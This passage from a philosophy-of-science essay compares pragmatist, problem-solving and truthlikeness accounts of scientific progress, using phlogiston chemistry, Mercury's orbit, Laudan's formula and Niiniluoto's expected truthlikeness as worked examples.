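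Critics often accuse pragmatists of calling any convenient belief true. Chang replies that whether our ideas work in practice "is most definitely not up to our whims and wishes". People choose the concepts they use to describe the world, but they cannot make an experiment succeed by thinking about it.

### Phlogiston and oxygen

The chemistry of burning is the main test of Chang's view that incompatible systems can both contain truths. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists believed that metals and combustible materials contained a substance called phlogiston, which escaped during burning. Joseph Priestley, in England, was one of the theory's ablest defenders. In France, Antoine Lavoisier replaced it in the 1770s and 1780s with the theory that burning things combine with oxygen. The table shows how the two theories describe the same work. A calx is the powder that a metal turns into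 when heated in air.

| What the chemist does | With phlogiston | With oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Burns charcoal in a closed jar until it goes out | The charcoal releases phlogiston until the air can hold no more | The charcoal combines with oxygen until too little is left |
| Heats a metal in air to make a calx | The metal loses phlogiston | The metal gains oxygen |
| Heats a calx with charcoal to recover the metal | The charcoal gives phlogiston to the calx | The charcoal takes oxygen from the calx |
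| Heats mercury calx alone and collects a gas in which candles burn brightly | The calx takes phlogiston from the air, leaving "dephlogisticated air" | The calx gives up its oxygen |

A chemist could rely on either description to recover a metal from its calx. Phlogiston also led Priestley to new results. In the early 1780s he thought "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen, was phlogiston, so he expected a calx to absorb it and turn into metal. He heated lead calx in the gas, and the gas disappeared as lead formed. In modern terms, the hydrogen combined with oxygen from the calx to make water.

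The theories do differ in what they predict about weight. Heating 100 grams of mercury calx gives about 92.6 grams of mercury and 7.4 grams of oxygen. If mercury were calx with phlogiston added, it should weigh more than the calx. Defenders of phlogiston had to suppose that it had negative weight, or that the calx lost something else as it absorbed phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory needed no such assumptions, and chemists could use it to account for the weights of many other substances.

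For a correspondence theorist, "Burning charcoal releases phlogiston" is false if phlogiston does not exist. Kitcher agrees with pragmatists that Lavoisier divided substances into new kinds, and that chemists could have divided them in other ways. But he denies that phlogiston was ever part of reality. Chang holds that phlogiston was real, and that statements about it were true, within the practices in which chemists could rely on it. He says the same of oxygen, which supports many more practices.

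Chang can call both statements true without contradiction, even though one system treats metals as compounds and the other treats them as elements, because he no longer takes "true" to mean that metals are exactly as a statement describes them. In his view, a statement in either system gets its degree of truth from what people can do by relying on it, and chemists relied on both successfully. He regards the systems as incommensurable, meaning that there is no common set of concepts and standards for comparing them point by point.

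### Progress by keeping and multiplying systems

If truth is a matter of what people can reliably do, then science progresses as people become able to do more. A new system may add to an old one without replacing it. Suppose phlogiston chemistry supports activities A, B and C, and oxygen chemistry supports B, C, D and E. Chemists who replace the first with the second gain D and E but lose A. If they keep both, they can do all five. Chang therefore wants scientists to preserve systems that still work, recover useful ideas that earlier scientists dropped, and develop new systems. He does not expect the systems to merge into one final theory.

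This account easily handles Rowbottom's example of sailors who navigate by treating the Earth as standing still inside a rotating sphere of stars. Niiniluoto had to explain the model's value as a secondary aim of applied science. For Chang, devising the model would be progress in the full sense because it would add to what people can coherently do. The drawback is that "The Earth stands still" is then true to some extent.

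### Objections to operational coherence

Critics point out that operational coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Someone may strike a match correctly and have the wind blow it out, or lightning may ignite the match before they strike it. Chang accepts this and claims only that coherent activities normally succeed. But he also holds that, in the end, we can verify that an activity is coherent only by seeing whether it achieves its aim. So after a single failure, we cannot tell whether the activity was incoherent or unlucky.

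A sensible fix is to look for repeatable success and to test a statement in other activities within the same system. Assuming that the Earth is motionless works well for navigation, but it gives the wrong result for Foucault's pendulum, a long pendulum whose plane of swing slowly turns as the Earth rotates. These tests make coherence a better guide to practice, but not a better guide than correspondence, because a correspondence theorist can run the same tests and treat failures as evidence that a statement is false.

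Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, argues that Chang leaves the standards of coherence ambiguous. On Dewulf's reading, individuals judge whether their own activities are coherent, and Chang does not make clear what limits their freedom to do so. For example, an astrologer might read a star chart to comfort a client. If the client goes home comforted, the astrologer may judge the activity a success, and the statements in the chart would then seem to become slightly more true.

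Chang has three safeguards against such cases: people must not be deceiving themselves, their activities must be fully coherent, and their success must have a causal connection with mind-independent reality. These would probably exclude the astrologer, since the position of the stars did not cause the client's relief. But Dewulf thinks that all three conflict with Chang's wish to treat success in science like success in daily life. People who cook a good dinner, for example, do not usually investigate the causes of their success. Dewulf suggests that standards could come from the community and history of a practice instead, but finds this hard to reconcile with Chang's defence of truth and progress. Such standards might not exclude astrology, which also has a community and a long history.

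Ibarra Santacruz (2026), in *Realismo activista revisitado*, accuses Chang of being too tolerant of discarded theories. If local success is enough for some truth, then flat-Earth theories and climate change denial may be partly true wherever someone manages to act on them. Chang recognises this problem of false beliefs that work. He answers that such beliefs support few significant activities, and that they become less true as better alternatives develop. He adds that keeping a coherent activity going is very hard in practice, so the standard is stricter than it sounds.

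Ibarra Santacruz replies that Chang needs to explain which activities are significant. It is also unclear what anyone gains by still calling a theory slightly true after a rival has overtaken it. Ibarra Santacruz would keep incompatible theories only if each does something the others cannot. Nuclear physicists have good reason to keep several models of the atomic nucleus, including one that represents it as particles in shells and another as clusters, because each works where the others do not. By contrast, phlogiston theory and oxygen theory were rival explanations of the same reactions, and oxygen theory now does everything phlogiston theory did, and does it better.

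This seems the right test for phlogiston, and Chang could largely accept it. If chemists can do activity A in the earlier example equally well with oxygen, keeping phlogiston adds nothing by his own measure. He and Ibarra Santacruz would still disagree about why oxygen supports more activities. Ibarra Santacruz thinks the world has an organisation of its own, which supports some practices and frustrates others whatever concepts people use. For example, a plant can poison an animal that has no concept of poison. Chang agrees that the world resists us, but he thinks we can say nothing useful about its structure apart from our practices.

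### Andersen's comparison with a bicycle wheel

Andersen (2023), in *Trueing*, proposes a pragmatist view that gives a model's target a larger role. Mechanics "true" a bicycle wheel by adjusting its spokes until the rim runs without wobbling. No wheel is perfectly true, and different combinations of spoke tension can straighten the same wheel. But a wheel that wobbles badly is worse than one that runs straight, whatever its owner thinks. Even a good wheel needs adjusting from time to time. Andersen suggests that scientists adjust models to fit their targets in the same way, by degrees and with continual maintenance.

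This helps explain how models with seemingly false assumptions can succeed. The ideal gas law treats molecules as having no size. Niiniluoto regards the law as false of real gases but close to the truth. Andersen would instead judge how well the whole model fits the gas, because a single assumption, like a single spoke, is neither in true nor out of true. On this view, van der Waals made progress by improving the fit.

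A physicist cannot look at gravity apart from all theories to see how well a model fits it, the way a mechanic can see the wheel wobble. Andersen accepts this and denies that scientists have "answers at the back of the book" to consult. Andersen thinks that in research at the limits of current knowledge, there is sometimes no clear difference between a claim being extremely well justified and being true. The comparison with the wheel is therefore more useful for models whose fit we can measure than for the question of what gravity is.

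### Mercury's orbit and what works

Newton's theory led astronomers to the right results wherever they had checked it before 1859, so James could say that it was true within the borders of their experience. Le Verrier's work on Mercury took them past those borders. Vulcan, the unseen planet he proposed, would have disturbed earlier beliefs as little as possible, as James demanded, but it led to nothing that astronomers could verify. Einstein's theory disturbed far more beliefs, but it led to the 43 arcseconds a century that astronomers had observed. In Dewey's terms, adding a planet was a key that had fitted the problem of Uranus's orbit but did not fit the problem of Mercury's.

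Chang would ask what astronomers can do by relying on Newton's theory or on Einstein's. Newton's theory misses 0.1035 arcseconds of the advance of Mercury's perihelion in each orbit. At the perihelion, 46 million kilometres from the Sun, that is a shift of about 23 kilometres, which astronomers can ignore when working out where to point a telescope next month. Over a century the shifts add up to about 9,600 kilometres, nearly twice the planet's diameter, so astronomers need Einstein's theory to account for old records of Mercury's position.

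This gives Einstein's theory a clear advantage in one activity without making Newton's theory false everywhere. Ibarra Santacruz reports that Chang takes the same view of quantum and classical mechanics, which he compares to electron and optical microscopes, each better for some purposes. Engineers use both Newton's mechanics and relativity to run GPS. For Chang, general relativity was progress because it added to what physicists could do, and giving up Newton's theory would have been a loss. Proposing Vulcan was not progress in this sense, because nobody managed to do anything reliably by assuming that it existed.

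Chang disagrees more sharply with Niiniluoto about what gravity is. Engineers can rely on the statement that gravity is a force when they design a bridge, and physicists can rely on the statement that it is a curvature of spacetime when they calculate Mercury's orbit. Chang can call both statements true to the extent that they support such work, whereas Niiniluoto thinks one is closer than the other to how gravity really is.

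## Progress measured by problems solved, prediction and control

Chang counts a gain in what people can reliably do as a gain in truth. Other philosophers measure progress by similar successes without redefining "true". They hold that science can progress whether its theories are true or false in the ordinary sense.

In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) complained that critics had mistaken him for an instrumentalist. He held that theories are true or false, that their terms purport to refer to things in the world, and that scientists should prefer theories about hidden structure to summaries of observations. But he saw no grounds for believing any theory true or nearly true, so he thought truth was useless as a goal.

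### Getting the observations right

Duhem held that the order a theory gives to experimental laws lasts, while the explanations physicists attach to it are replaced. He thought that theories approach a "natural classification", which he compared to a zoologist's grouping of the vertebrates. That grouping seems to reflect real kinship, although the zoologist has only compared organs. If two theories imply the same experimental laws, a strict instrumentalist can call one more convenient, but Duhem can also call it more natural, though he admitted that no experiment could prove this.

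Van Fraassen holds that science aims at empirical adequacy, which suggests a simpler measure of progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could say that one empirically adequate theory is better than another if it implies more true statements about observable things. The comparison is clearest when the better theory implies everything about observable things that the other does, and more.

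Successive theories rarely fit this pattern, because a new theory often corrects the predictions of the old one. Galileo held that a falling body gains speed at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, this rate rises very slightly as the body nears the Earth, so it implies only something close to Galileo's law. Van Fraassen also cannot easily extend the measure to theories that make some false predictions. If he requires the better theory to have more true observational consequences and no new false ones, Tichý and Miller's proof against Popper applies, since joining two observational statements with "and" or "if" gives another observational statement. He would do better to score predictions by their distance from the observed values, as Niiniluoto's measure does.

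Empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. Van Fraassen therefore needs to distinguish real from estimated progress as much as Niiniluoto does, though he would apply the distinction only to truths about what is observable.

### Kuhn's puzzles and what revolutions lose

Kuhn described most research as "normal science", in which a community works within a paradigm. A paradigm includes theories, instruments, shared values and model solutions to past problems, and it determines which puzzles are worth attempting. For Kuhn, scientists have solved a puzzle when their answer is sufficiently similar to one of these model solutions. Normal science therefore progresses by accumulating solutions, and the community can see for itself that it is progressing.

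Puzzles that resist solution may eventually lead scientists to replace their paradigm. McCoy, in *Understanding the Progress of Science*, lists two conditions that Kuhn thought a new paradigm must meet for scientists to accept it. It must promise to solve an outstanding problem that seems impossible to solve any other way, and it must preserve much of the old paradigm's ability to solve problems.

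The second condition allows for some losses. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's followers had no comparable explanation and did not think they needed one. Philosophers call such cases Kuhn losses. When a revolution involves these losses, it is progress only if the gains outweigh them, and Kuhn gave no way to compare the two.

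Bird objects that Kuhn and Laudan never explain what solving problems is good for, if not truth or knowledge. McCoy answers that it tests understanding. Someone who solves a new puzzle shows that they can use the paradigm's resources, and could not have known the solution beforehand. McCoy's answer brings Kuhn close to Dellsén, who measures progress by what scientists can explain and predict. But Kuhn and Dellsén disagree about whether a solution has to be correct to give understanding.

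### Laudan's formula

Laudan tried to supply the missing scale in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He divided problems into two kinds. An empirical problem is something about the natural world that seems to need explaining, such as why heavy objects fall. A conceptual problem is a fault in the theory itself, such as vagueness or inconsistency, or a conflict with another well-founded theory or doctrine, including a philosophical one. An anomaly, in his sense, is an empirical problem that a theory fails to solve but a rival solves. The effectiveness of a theory is then

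S − A − C

where S is the number of empirical problems it solves, A the number of its anomalies and C the number of conceptual problems it generates, with each problem weighted by its importance. Science progresses when later theories score higher than earlier ones.

The result can depend on the weights, as two imaginary theories show.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical problems solved | 12 | 10 |
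| Anomalies | 3 | 2 |
| Conceptual problems | 4 | 1 |
| Score if every problem counts as 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Score if a conceptual problem counts as ¼ | 8 | 7.75 |

If a conceptual problem has weight w, theory A scores 9 − 4w and theory B scores 8 − w. The scores are equal when w is one third, so replacing A with B is progress for someone who gives conceptual problems more weight than that, and a step backwards for someone who gives them less. Laudan called his model a sketch and admitted that it still lacked clear criteria for weighting problems, or even for telling one problem from another.

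Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993) counts one major conceptual problem against his theory: compounds such as hydrogen chloride are acids but contain no oxygen. Justus von Liebig's rival theory, which explained acids by their hydrogen, had three. Chemists nevertheless preferred Liebig's theory between 1840 and 1885. Laudan could reply that Liebig's theory solved more empirical problems, or that Lavoisier's one problem was worse than Liebig's three. The second reply is plausible, since an acid without oxygen looks like a straightforward counterexample. But if philosophers decide how much each problem counts after the event, they can make Laudan's formula agree with almost any choice that chemists made.

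Solved problems are hard to count even without weighting them. Newton's theory gives the orbit of Mars, which we might call one solved problem, but it also gives the planet's position at every moment, which makes infinitely many. Koertge (1981) raised this objection to Laudan in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*. Laudan replied that a theory gets credit only for implying states of affairs that people have already observed. That always keeps the count finite, but it doesn't settle whether a thousand recorded positions of Mars are one problem or a thousand. If they are a thousand, the theory's score rises whenever astronomers record another position.

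Koertge also asked whether an almanac solves the problem of when the Moon will be full. For Laudan, a theory solves a problem if, together with the starting conditions, it implies a description of the state of affairs that poses the problem. A list of dates implies that the Moon will be full on those dates, so excluding almanacs requires a further condition. Most people would want a solution to explain the date as well as imply it.

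### Oresme and the goat's blood

The example of Oresme's goat's blood, which Dellsén used against Bird, comes from Bird's own argument against Kuhn and Laudan. Bird imagines Oresme's contemporaries devising a theory which implies that goat's blood splits diamonds, then extending it to other effects that do not exist. They would have accumulated solutions, which counts as progress by Laudan's measure, but Bird thinks it obvious that they would have made no progress.

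Koertge points out that Laudan's definition of a problem requires only that somebody think the puzzling state of affairs is real. Koertge imagines a farmer who believes that little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. The scientific problem is why he sees them, but Laudan's definition also gives credit for explaining why they are there.

The simplest repair is to count a problem only if the thing to be explained really happens. Goat's blood does not split diamonds, so there is no problem to solve. The repaired measure depends on truth about observable things, as van Fraassen's does, but not on the truth of theories. Ptolemy still gets credit for explaining why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Laudan insists on this credit, and says that working scientists would give it too. He seems right, because the planets do appear to move backwards and astronomers could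 use Ptolemy's theory to predict when, even though his explanation was false. Niiniluoto would say that science aims to solve problems, provided that this means finding solutions that are true or close to the truth.

The repair does not answer Bird's second example, in which a community that has long used a false theory to solve many problems adopts a true theory that at first solves fewer. By Laudan's measure, the change is a step backwards. Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, and would advise the community to develop the new theory but accept the old one until the new one catches up. Similarly, he thinks it was reasonable in the sixteenth century to work on Copernicus's theory but not yet to accept it. This advice is sensible for people who cannot tell which theory is true, but Laudan's measure of progress has the drawback of implying that a community that adopted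 the true theory early would have done better to wait.

### Prediction and control

Some philosophers measure scientific progress by what science enables people to do. The American statistician L. J. Savage took this view furthest, holding that to accept a hypothesis is to decide to act as if it were true, so science produces recommendations for action rather than knowledge. Progress would then depend on how well the results serve the purposes of whoever is acting, and the same result might be progress for one person and a loss for another.

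Nicholas Rescher proposed a more moderate version in 1977. He accepted a qualified realism about theories but measured progress by "the increasing success of applications in problem-solving and control". In 2014, Heather Douglas proposed measuring it by an increased capacity to "predict, control, manipulate, and intervene in various contexts". These standards easily accommodate Kuhn losses such as the one chemists suffered when they gave up phlogiston. The old explanation of why metals are alike did not help anyone make a metal, so by these standards losing it did not set chemistry back.

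Niiniluoto objects that such accounts turn scientific progress into technological progress based on science. An engineer who uses Newton's laws to build a better bridge has increased our control over nature without adding to physics. Douglas can reply that the objection rests on the distinction between pure and applied science, which she wants to give up. Her account also includes prediction, which does not require control. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse but cannot control it. The objection is therefore stronger against Rescher than against Douglas.

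It still counts to some extent against both. When geologists concluded that an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago, they could predict what they would find in rocks of that age. But the rocks interested them mainly as evidence of the impact. Douglas can count the predictions as progress, but she has no obvious way to count the discovery they supported.

### Useful problems

In *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*, Shan argues that Kuhn and Laudan neglected the work of defining problems. On his account, science progresses if scientists propose more useful research problems together with solutions to them. A problem and its solution are useful if other researchers can repeat how the problem was defined and solved, and if this approach gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and raising new testable ones in more areas.

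His main example is the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that cells throw off particles called gemmules, which circulate through the body and pass to the offspring. This brought many facts together, but nobody could reliably test it by experiment. In 1865 Gregor Mendel had asked the narrower question of how paired traits of pea plants are distributed over successive generations. He counted the plants of each kind and found regular proportions. In 1900 Carl Correns repeated Mendel's work on peas, and Hugo de Vries found the same proportions in other species. William Bateson and others then applied the approach to animal breeding, the study of cells and human medicine.

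Biologists largely ignored Mendel's paper for 35 years. This is awkward for Kuhn and Laudan, who hold that a scientific community can tell whether it is making progress. Shan drops that assumption and, like Niiniluoto and Bird, allows for progress that nobody has noticed.

Shan also says that his account needs no numbers, because we only have to ask whether a new approach solves problems that the old one did not and raises more testable ones. But his own example involves losses, since Darwin had meant gemmules to explain how some animals regrow a lost limb, and Mendel's experiments did not address that question. Someone still has to judge that the gain outweighed the loss. Darwin also wanted to explain how the effects of using a limb pass from parent to child, but biologists now generally deny that this happens in the way he supposed. This is a real case of Oresme's difficulty. Requiring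 the framework to be reliable may exclude it, but only because reliability involves the truth about what can be observed.

Shan uses the same history against Douglas. De Vries spent two decades revising Darwin's theory to fit new findings about cells, and Shan considers this progress although it is doubtful that his work gave anyone more control over heredity. Bird and Dellsén object that Shan's account is too narrow. Their example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the discovery of X-rays, which they count as progress although it did not involve a new model of how to do research.

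### Rorty on truth as a goal

The American philosopher Richard Rorty gave a different reason for leaving truth out of the aims of science. *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* (Rorty 1998) starts from the pragmatist principle that a distinction that makes no difference to practice should make none to philosophy. Suppose an astronomer doubts whether a certain comet will return. The astronomer can settle the doubt only by looking for reasons for and against, and has no further step for checking whether the belief is true as well as justified. Rorty concludes that trying to believe what is true is the same activity as trying to believe what is justified, so truth is not a separate goal.

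Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, quotes Rorty as "perfectly ready to admit" that truth and justification are different concepts. A belief can be justified but false. Rorty's point is that this difference gives inquirers nothing to do beyond justifying their beliefs.

Olsson answers with a theory of goals from management research, which holds that a good goal should both guide and motivate people, but that the goals that guide best often motivate least. He imagines someone with a detector for a dangerous pollutant, which sometimes gives a wrong reading. Their goal could be just to use the detector, or to use it and find out correctly whether the air is safe. Afterwards they cannot tell whether they have achieved the second goal, but it is the more inspiring one. Olsson suggests that scientists keep truth as a distant goal and justification as the one they work by. The research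 he cites is about goals in general, and how much truth motivates scientists is an empirical question. But his example also supports the stronger point that wanting a correct answer gives someone a reason to build a better detector, which they would not have if they only wanted to use the detector.

Rorty could say that building a better detector is just seeking better justification. Huw Price, who shares Rorty's dislike of correspondence, asks why people would seek better justification once they have good reasons. Knowles (2026), in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, retells Price's story of an imaginary tribe whose members criticise one another for insincerity and for lacking reasons, but never for being wrong. If two of them have good reasons for opposite opinions, they shrug and walk away, whereas we usually think that one of the two must be mistaken and keep arguing. For Price, this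 is the practical difference between truth and justification that Rorty could not find.

Rorty replied that justification is social from the start, so such a tribe is barely conceivable. Price answered that this was his point, because the norm of truth is so pervasive that our practices would be hardly recognisable without it. When he first told the story, in 2003, he had also pointed out that people can challenge the standards of a whole community. Knowles doubts that Price's account is enough, because people who learned that the norm of truth exists only to keep them arguing might stop feeling bound by it. They would have a reason to respect the norm if arguing helped them get their surroundings right, but that is close to the picture of truth that Price and Rorty both reject.

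Rorty's argument also proves more than most of the philosophers in this debate would want. We can check now whether a theory is right about next year's observations only by assessing the present evidence for it. If that makes truth useless as a goal, it makes empirical adequacy useless too. Laudan's measure largely avoids this problem because it counts only what people have already observed. The astronomers who searched for Vulcan had a good justification for believing it existed, since the same reasoning had led to Neptune, but they still wanted to know whether the planet was there.

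### Mercury's orbit by these measures

General relativity ranks above Newton's theory on each of these accounts, though not always for the same reason or from the same date. For van Fraassen, its better predictions are a gain in empirical adequacy. It also meets Kuhn's two conditions, because it solved a problem outstanding since 1859 and kept nearly all of Newton's successful predictions.

By Laudan's definition, the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory left unexplained in the precession of Mercury's orbit became an anomaly for it only when a rival theory explained them. If Einstein's was the first to do so, Newton's theory lost a point in November 1915 and Einstein's gained one, although neither Newton's theory nor the observations had changed. Each theory also has a conceptual problem. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, and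 Einstein's theory conflicts with quantum mechanics. If each conflict subtracts w points, Newton's theory scores −1 − w on these items and Einstein's scores 1 − w, so Einstein's leads by 2 whatever the value of w.

An earlier rival to Einstein's theory came from the American astronomer Asaph Hall, who proposed in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^2.00000016 rather than 1/r². For a nearly circular orbit, this makes the perihelion advance by about an extra π × 0.00000016, or 5.03 × 10⁻⁷ radians, in each revolution, almost exactly what Einstein's formula gives for Mercury. Hall had picked the exponent to produce this result. Both laws imply the observed advance, so both count as solutions under Laudan's definition. By 1903, Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion had ruled out Hall's law. On Shan's account, it was a poor solution even before then, because it gave astronomers no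 new problems worth pursuing. Einstein's theory led them to measure the bending of starlight by the Sun, and later to look for gravitational waves.

By Rescher's standard of control, Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit was little progress in 1915, because nobody can alter the orbit. The practical gain came some sixty years later, with navigation satellites. Their clocks run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground because of gravity and motion combined, and light travels some 11 kilometres in that time. Engineers have to correct for the difference to keep the system accurate. Douglas can date the progress to 1915 because she counts prediction as well as control.

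## Whether nearness to the truth can be estimated

Scientists can check a prediction, but they cannot compare a theory of gravity with the true account of gravity, because they do not have that account. Niiniluoto's measure of truthlikeness has the same problem, since nobody can calculate it without the true answer. Laudan concluded that neither truth nor nearness to it could be a rational goal for science.

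### Laudan's requirements for a rational goal

Laudan argued in 1981 that a goal is irrational if we do not know how to achieve it, could not recognise that we had achieved it, and could not tell whether we were getting closer. He thought true theories were such a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had objected that science may sometimes arrive at the truth anyway. Laudan agreed, but replied that seeking the truth is still irrational if nobody can tell when we have found it.

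Many realists had already retreated from truth to ever closer approximations of it. Laudan thought this didn't help, because nobody had a plausible criterion for telling which of two theories is closer to the truth. In 1984 he dismissed such talk as "so much mumbo jumbo". But he had not claimed that a criterion was impossible, and had written that he would be delighted if someone found one.

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan called unsuitable goals "utopian" and distinguished three kinds, which Cíntora, in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, sets out:

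- A goal is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature make it impossible to achieve.
- A goal is semantically utopian if its supporters cannot say clearly what it is. Laudan thought this was often true of simplicity and elegance.
- A goal is epistemically utopian if its supporters can define it but have no criterion for telling when they have reached it. Laudan put truth, understood as correspondence, in this group.

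Cíntora objects that these rules would make it irrational to pursue wisdom, happiness or perfect justice. He argues that people need such ideals because nobody can say in advance how much self-knowledge, for example, would be enough. He also accuses Laudan of confusing difficult goals with impossible ones. A Soviet dissident in the 1950s had very little chance of winning political freedom, but was not irrational to try.

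Justice is a better example than the dissident, because Laudan did not rule out goals that are merely unlikely. Nobody expects a perfectly just society, but people can tell that abolishing slavery brought theirs closer to being one. Justice is therefore a rational goal under Laudan's 1981 wording, by which a goal is irrational only if it fails all three of his conditions. His stricter 1984 wording rules out any goal that we could not recognise on reaching it. The earlier wording is more reasonable, and under it the case against truth as a goal depends on whether scientists can tell that they are getting closer to it.

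### Kuhn's backward-looking standard

Kuhn avoided this difficulty by measuring progress from where scientists started. His model was biological evolution, in which species adapt to their surroundings without heading for a fixed goal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, he moved from a historical to an evolutionary philosophy of science late in his career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pianist who wants to keep improving and can compare this year's playing with last year's without imagining a perfect pianist.

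But distance from the starting point does not distinguish improvement from decline. In the earlier example, the possible numbers of planets run from 0 to 10 and the truth is 8. Astronomers who change their answer from "2" to "7" move just as far as those who change it from "7" to "2". Judging whether the pianist has improved also requires some standard of good playing, such as hitting fewer wrong notes.

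In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn says that scientists value accurate predictions and theories that let them formulate and solve puzzles. Where possible, they also want theories to be simple, consistent and plausible. He thought that scientists mostly agree when they judge accuracy but often differ over the other values. Einstein, for example, found an inconsistency in the early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary research to remove it. The values can also conflict, because the more accurate of two theories may be less consistent.

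Niiniluoto combines the two points of view. Real progress depends on how far science still is from the truth, but scientists have to estimate that distance from the evidence they already have. Each inquiry has its own target, and Levi called such goals "myopic" rather than "messianic".

### Expected truthlikeness

Scientists who do not know which answer is true may still have evidence that makes some answers more probable than others. They can work out what their own answer would score if each possible answer were the true one. They then average these scores, giving more weight to the more probable cases. For an answer g and evidence e, this average is

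ver(g | e) = P(h₁ | e) × Tr(g, h₁) + P(h₂ | e) × Tr(g, h₂) + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the complete answers, P(h₁ | e) is the probability of h₁ on the evidence, and Tr(g, h₁) is the score that g would have if h₁ were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result expected truthlikeness. For Niiniluoto, a change of answer is estimated progress if it raises ver, just as it is real progress if it raises Tr.

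Suppose that misleading evidence gives a probability of 0.7 to there being 7 planets, 0.2 to 8 and 0.1 to 9. With the same weights as before (a = 0.6 and b = 0.3), the answer "7" would score 1 if there were 7 planets, 0.932 if there were 8 and 0.867 if there were 9. Its expected truthlikeness is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.932 + 0.1 × 0.867 = 0.973

The answer "8" would score 0.931, 1 and 0.933 in the same three cases, so its expected truthlikeness is

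0.7 × 0.931 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.933 = 0.945

Astronomers who change their answer from "8" to "7" therefore raise its expected truthlikeness from 0.945 to 0.973. But there are 8 planets, so its actual truthlikeness falls from 1 to 0.932, even though the astronomers responded sensibly to their evidence. The table compares some other answers.

| Answer | Probability | Expected truthlikeness | Real truthlikeness |
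|---|---|---|---|
| "7 or 8" | 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| "7, 8 or 9" | 1 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| "7" | 0.7 | 0.973 | 0.932 |
| "8" | 0.2 | 0.945 | 1 |
| "6" | 0 | 0.905 | 0.865 |
| "9" | 0.1 | 0.890 | 0.932 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Expected truthlikeness differs from probability. The evidence rules out "6", yet "6" has a higher expected truthlikeness than "9" because it is close to the most probable number. This matters to realists who think present theories are false, because a theory that scientists know is false can still have high expected truthlikeness. The table also shows the value of caution. By changing "8" to "7 or 8", astronomers would gain more expected truthlikeness than by changing it to "7", and would lose only 0.008 in real truthlikeness.

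Piscopo and Birattari complained in 2010 that these estimates are not objective, because they change with the evidence. Niiniluoto answers that every claim about the world is fallible in this way. He thinks we can ask, at most, that ver approach Tr as scientists gather more evidence of the right kind. If later observations gave 8 planets a probability of 0.9, and 7 and 9 a probability of 0.05 each, "8" would have an expected truthlikeness of 0.993 and "7" only 0.932. Astronomers would then have good reason to return to "8".

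This is a good answer to Laudan if being able to tell that we are getting closer to the truth means having good evidence that we are. The answer would not satisfy him if he requires a test that cannot go wrong, but few goals in science or ordinary life would meet that requirement. The more serious difficulty is that scientists may not be able to find suitable probabilities.

### Where the probabilities come from

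The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares truthlikeness to a coin's tendency to land heads, which nobody can observe directly but people can estimate from tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100. Someone who began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely would estimate the tendency at 71/102, or about 0.70. Someone who began by strongly believing the coin was fair, as if they had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, would estimate about 0.60. With enough evidence, the starting belief hardly matters. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the two estimates would be 0.700 and 0.698.

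Theories of gravity are different, because scientists cannot list all the possibilities. In 1900 no physicist could have given general relativity a probability, since nobody had thought of it. If the true answer is missing from the list, further evidence cannot raise its probability, and the estimates need not approach the real values. The probabilities are also hard to check. We can find out whether it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, but we have no record of how often theories of gravity with a probability of 70% turned out to be true.

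The formula also does not require the probabilities to rest on evidence. An astronomer with no evidence might give each of the eleven possible numbers of planets the same probability. With the present weights, guessing "5" would then raise expected truthlikeness from 0.70 to 0.82, because a number in the middle cannot be very far wrong. It would be strange to call this guess estimated progress, so a rise in ver should count as estimated progress only if good evidence supports the probabilities. Niiniluoto accepts that the evidence and the probabilities may be misleading. He considers estimating truthlikeness as difficult as the problem of induction, which is how to justify conclusions about what we have not observed.

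Estimates are easier for past theories. Niiniluoto proposes adding our present theory to the evidence and then scoring earlier theories against it. If we treat general relativity as certain, we can ask how close Newton's theory came to it. Historians can use this method to compare Newton with Galileo, for example, but it cannot show that the change from Newton to Einstein was progress, because it assumes that Einstein was right.

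### Miller's objection from vocabulary

Estimating nearness to the truth also requires distances between the possible answers. In 1974 David Miller, one of the two logicians who refuted Popper's definition of truthlikeness, argued that these distances depend on the words we use to state the answers.

In Tichý's example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and we can judge a description of it by counting its mistakes. Miller calls weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is therefore hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

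| Ordinary description | Mistakes | Same description in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

By Niiniluoto's measure, with the usual weights, "cold, rainy and windy" scores 0.78 in the ordinary vocabulary and "cold, dry and still" scores 0.33. In the new vocabulary they exchange scores, so "cold, dry and still" is closer to the truth. The change of vocabulary reverses the order of these two false descriptions, even though it doesn't make any true description false.

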